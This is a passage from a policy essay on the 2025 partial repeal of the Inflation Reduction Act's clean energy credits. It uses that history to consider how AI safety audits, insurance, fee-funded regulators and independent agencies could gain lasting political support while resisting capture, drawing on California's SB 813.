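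Later that month the House passed the repeal by 215 votes to 214, so a few of the 14 could have stopped it. Inside Climate News' *House Republicans Have Passed a Bill to Gut the IRA* reported that 13 of them voted yes and that Garbarino missed the vote but had meant to support the bill. Don Bacon, who had once defended the Open Skies Treaty, was among the 13. Buddy Carter of Georgia, whose district had seven projects and 4,462 jobs connected to the Act, also voted yes. In March he had said of the credits, "For me, it's not a red line" (Brugger (2025), in *Green credits not a hill to die on for supportive Republicans*).

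The final law, which President Trump signed on 4 July 2025, treated the credits very differently from one another. The table draws mainly on the Congressional Research Service's *IRA Tax Credit Repeal in the FY2025 Reconciliation Law* (2025).

| Who received the credit | What the 2025 law did |
|---|---|
| New wind and solar plants | Ended it unless construction began before 5 July 2026 or the plant runs before 2028 |
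| Buyers of electric vehicles | Ended it after 30 September 2025 |
| Factories making clean energy parts | Cut its projected cost by about half |
| Power plants begun before 2025 | No significant change |
| New nuclear and other zero-emission plants | Kept it in full if construction begins before 2033 |
| Existing nuclear plants | Kept it |
| Carbon capture | Kept it, and raised it by about 40 percent for carbon that companies reuse |

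Congress also kept the credits for energy storage and biofuels. Most of the surviving credits came with new restrictions on companies with ties to China and some other countries.

### Why the defenders lost

Three years may have been too short, because many of the factories were still unbuilt in 2025 and had no workers to complain to Congress. The political scientists Parrish Bergquist and Michael Shepherd doubt this explanation in the Kleinman Center's *Breaking Down or Charging Up*, a study of two Ford battery plants in Michigan and Kentucky. Both states had been trying to attract carmakers for decades, and Ford announced the Kentucky plant before the Act passed, so passing it earlier would not have brought the jobs forward by much.

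But Bergquist and Shepherd also found that most of the future workers were not there yet, while residents who disliked the Michigan plant already were, and they voted out three township officials who had supported it. The shortage of defenders therefore seems to be partly a matter of time. The local leaders who had recruited Ford did not defend the credits either, because they thought their own project was safe. "No taking away incentives is going to change that," they said. In December 2025 Ford announced that it would turn both plants away from electric vehicles and lay off many of the Kentucky workers.

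Voters were no more help in defending these policies. Gazmararian, Jensen and Tingley (2026), in *Why Biden-era clean energy investment policies had limited political returns*, surveyed more than 5,000 Americans in 2024. People who lived near a new project were more likely to have noticed it but no more likely to credit President Biden. DeSmith's *For policymakers, standing behind the curtain comes with risks* reports that 49 percent of respondents thought their governor was at least partly responsible, while 41 percent thought Biden was. In Pierson's terms, the benefits were visible but not traceable. A politician in Weirton, West Virginia, told Gazmararian that credit for the town's new battery factory belonged to Baby Dog, the governor's dog, which had its own seat at ribbon-cuttings (Heatmap's *A New Theory About Why Biden's Big Climate Law Failed*).

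Many observers blame partisanship for the repeal, but partisanship alone can't explain why the same majority kept the nuclear, storage and carbon capture credits from the same Democratic law. Republicans did face partisan pressure. The repeal was part of a bill containing most of Trump's domestic agenda, and a Republican who voted against it risked a primary challenge. Of the 38 House Republicans who demanded full repeal, 28 held seats where a primary challenger was a bigger threat than any Democrat. Thom Tillis, the senator who spoke most openly about the lobbying against clean energy, no longer had an election to worry about, as Inside Climate News' *On Senate Floor, Tillis Offered Inside Look Into the Lobbying* noted. Nordhaus, in *After the Green Vortex*, thinks the vote discredited the theory that green spending can win Republican support.

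The pattern of cuts fits better with defenders each saving their own credit. Gazmararian told Heatmap that trade groups had lobbied for particular provisions, and that carmakers seemed to work harder for the factory credit than for the one their customers received. The oil industry lobbied on carbon capture and hydrogen, and the House draft eased some members' worries by preserving the biofuel credits. Congress also kept the credits for plants begun before 2025, although cancelling those credits would have saved over $100 billion by a 2023 estimate. This gave the companies that had already invested, which were the best placed to fight the cuts, less reason to do so.

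Partisanship probably decided that Congress would cut a lot, and lobbying influenced where the cuts fell. Even that influence is weak evidence that the Act created defenders, because the nuclear, oil and ethanol industries had Republican allies long before 2022. The storage and factory credits are better candidates for having created them. Kupzok (2025), in *New Foreign Affairs article on IRA rollback, climate policy coalitions*, still considers the strategy the most promising way to build a coalition for climate policy. Clean investment has not collapsed, though it was 9 percent lower in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, according to Rhodium Group's *Clean Investment Monitor*.

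The credits also cost the Treasury money when Republicans were looking for savings to pay for tax cuts, a weakness AI rules need not share. Ending the vehicle credits alone should save $190 billion over ten years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Economic Perspectives on Electric Vehicle Tax Credits*. If a rule makes one company buy something from another, as the ozone treaty did for DuPont's customers, the seller's income doesn't come from the Treasury, so Congress can't save that money by repealing the rule. But the companies that pay may organise against it.

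### Who could earn a living from AI rules

California has gone furthest with private verifiers. SB 813, which Governor Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, requires a state agency to designate "independent verification organizations" with proven skill in assessing the risks of AI systems. A companion law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors (CIO Dive).

The first version of SB 813 would have given developers a much larger stake. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) explains that certification by an approved private body would have protected a developer from civil lawsuits over harm its AI caused. Legislators weakened this protection to a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which an injured person could try to rebut, and then removed the presumption. Under the final text in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), a court may consider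 an audit but need not treat it as decisive, and no company has to hire a verifier.

Verifiers will therefore gain a state designation but no guaranteed customers. The agency has until 1 January 2028 to write the application rules, so verifiers may wait more than a year even for the designation. Removing the shield was defensible, because the shield would have made injured people bear the losses from a bad certificate. But its removal also took away developers' main reason to want the scheme.

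If developers had to buy insurance, insurers would benefit immediately, and the inspectors they hired would benefit soon after. California has a narrow version of this rule, which requires companies testing driverless cars on public roads to show that they can pay $5 million in damages. It has no similar rule for general-purpose models. American nuclear reactor operators have had to carry insurance since 1957, and in return the law caps what they owe after an accident. Congress has renewed this arrangement several times, most recently in 2024 for 40 years. The nuclear industry defends it largely because of the cap, which resembles the protection legislators removed from SB 813.

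Regulators funded by fees would not depend on annual votes for their budgets, and the companies paying the fees might also defend them. American drug companies have paid for much of the Food and Drug Administration's review work since 1992. They support renewing the fees every five years because an agency with less money would take longer to approve their drugs. While AI developers can release models without approval, they have nothing to gain from faster review and would see a fee as a tax. An earlier draft of SB 813 let a state commission charge fees to verifiers, but the final law does not. New York may be closest to this model because its new AI oversight office is part of a department that charges the banks and insurers it supervises for most of its costs.

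Governments could also prefer assessed systems when they buy AI. The United States already has a stricter rule for cloud computing. Its FedRAMP programme requires a service to have a security authorisation before federal agencies use it, and accredited private firms do much of the testing. Officials started the programme in 2011, and Congress wrote it into law in 2022. It covers AI sold as a cloud service, but it checks whether government data is secure, not whether a model is dangerous.

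Within months, a government could start giving preference in its contracts to developers that pass a safety assessment, because it can change its own contract terms without a new law. Developers that had already passed would then want their rivals to face the same test. But the next government could drop the preference as quickly, and a developer that sells mostly to businesses might not care about it.

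### Paying for audits without buying the result

A verifier earns its fee whether or not the assessment finds anything. Like the makers of HCFCs who resisted further cuts, or BSI when it lobbied to keep dataset testing, it will defend the rule that brings in money, even if that rule doesn't protect people. An insurer's interests fit safety better, because it loses money when a model causes harm, but it loses only what the policy covers. If a hypothetical policy pays out at most $1 billion, the insurer has no more reason to prevent a $100 billion disaster than a $1 billion accident.

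Developers may also gain influence over the people who check them. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy*, define regulatory capture as a policy outcome against the public interest that industry brought about by influencing policymakers. By this definition, an auditor who lobbies for an audit law has not been captured, and neither has a regulator who takes good advice from a company. They list 15 ways industry exerts influence, including targeting private bodies that do a regulator's job, such as auditors and standards organisations. The most common concern among the 17 AI policy experts they interviewed was agenda-setting, in which companies steer attention towards some problems and measurements and away from others.

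SB 813 addresses the crudest form of capture. A verifier may accept payment at market rates from the company it assesses, but the payment can't depend on the result. The verifier must also manage conflicts of interest and report changes in its funding every year. A disappointed client can still hire another verifier next time. Suppose a verifier has five clients that pay equal fees. Failing one of them puts a fifth of the verifier's income at risk, and the other four will hear about it. There are so few frontier developers that a specialist verifier could easily be in this position.

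Wei and colleagues suggest funding private regulators independently of industry. A government could pay them from taxes, but then the auditors would be vulnerable to budget cuts, as the chemical weapons inspectors in The Hague are. A compromise is to charge all large developers a levy and let an agency choose who audits whom. The auditors would still depend on the regime for their income, so they would defend it, but no single client could dismiss them.

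Good evidence from outside AI supports this design. In an experiment in Gujarat, India, economists and the state regulator assigned auditors to factories at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. The auditors reported pollution more truthfully, and the factories polluted less. AI audits would be harder to recheck, however, because measuring a chimney's emissions is easier than judging whether a model is safe.

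### Tests that outlive their purpose

A rule with loyal defenders can last too long. American railway unions defended laws that required a fireman on trains well after steam engines had given way to diesels, which have no fire to tend. The unions argued, plausibly, that a second pair of eyes made trains safer, but they were also protecting jobs. AI tests are likely to become obsolete much faster than steam engines did. A firm that has bought equipment and trained staff for one test will argue for keeping it, and so will a developer whose models pass it.

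One answer is to make the process hard to repeal and the technical details easy to change. The ozone treaty worked this way, and SB 813 partly does too. The California law lets verifiers propose their own methods when they apply, rather than naming a test that models must pass. The agency must regularly review its criteria and revise them as technology and good practice change. The working groups that advise it must include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, which should make it harder for one company to write the criteria around its own product. This also gives the companies a part in setting the agenda.

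If officials can easily update a rule, they can also easily weaken it, as the EPA did with its limits on refrigerant use. Legislators could let an agency tighten a standard but not loosen it, as American law does for the energy efficiency of appliances. This works for refrigerators because everyone measures efficiency in the same units. But if an agency switches from testing an AI model's knowledge of how to make a pathogen to testing whether the model can help a novice make one, nobody can say for certain whether the standard has become stricter or looser. Under a ban on loosening, lawsuits could then keep the old test in place.

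Legislators may be safer writing into law the parts that don't depend on the technology. They could require an outside assessment before release, say who chooses and pays the assessor, and make the results public, while leaving the tests and pass marks to the agency. An unfriendly agency could still choose weak tests, but it would have to do so in public, and verifiers with a reputation to protect might object.

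### The race to regulate

*Regulating AI*, a 2025 chapter by the Stanford political economist Steven Callander, explains why waiting to regulate a technology can make rules harder to pass. People learn what harm a technology does mostly by using it, so a careful legislator wants to see it in use before writing rules. But use makes the industry grow, and a larger industry has more power to block rules it dislikes, so by the time the legislator knows which rule is right, it may be too late to pass it. Callander traces that power to the number of voters who depend on the industry, its public image, its money, and how its supporters are spread across electoral districts.

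Suppose it takes six years of widespread use to learn which rule is best, and after four years the industry can block anything it opposes (again, the numbers are invented). A legislature that waits for the answer will be too late to act on it, but if it writes the rule in the third year, it will probably get some details wrong. It can sensibly use the third year to create an agency with the authority to write the rule in the sixth. Setting the details early is riskier, because the first companies in a market are also the first to gain political influence. Callander expects them to lobby for standards that suit their own technology, and expects later companies to copy that technology so that nobody can use the standards against them.

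Callander's main remedy is to give authority over AI to an independent agency, preferably a new one. In the United States, a later majority would usually need 60 Senate votes to take that authority away. Callander wonders how different American finance would look if the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had existed before the abuses of the 2000s. But although the bureau draws its money from the Federal Reserve so that Congress can't cut its funding in annual spending bills, the July 2025 law that cut the clean energy credits also lowered the cap on that money by almost half. A budget law of that kind needs only a simple majority in the Senate, so the supermajority rule protects an agency's legal powers better than its funding.

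The chapter's other remedy is to stop economic strength from turning into political strength, for example by keeping the companies with the most money separate from those with the most jobs and the best public image. A divided industry would compete in politics as well as in the market, and rivals would tell officials about each other's risks. Some of this has happened without a regulator arranging it. Anthropic and the president of OpenAI backed opposing sides in the 2026 elections, and Nvidia and its biggest customers disagreed over chip exports. But companies that disagree about how much to regulate AI could still unite against a levy on all of them.
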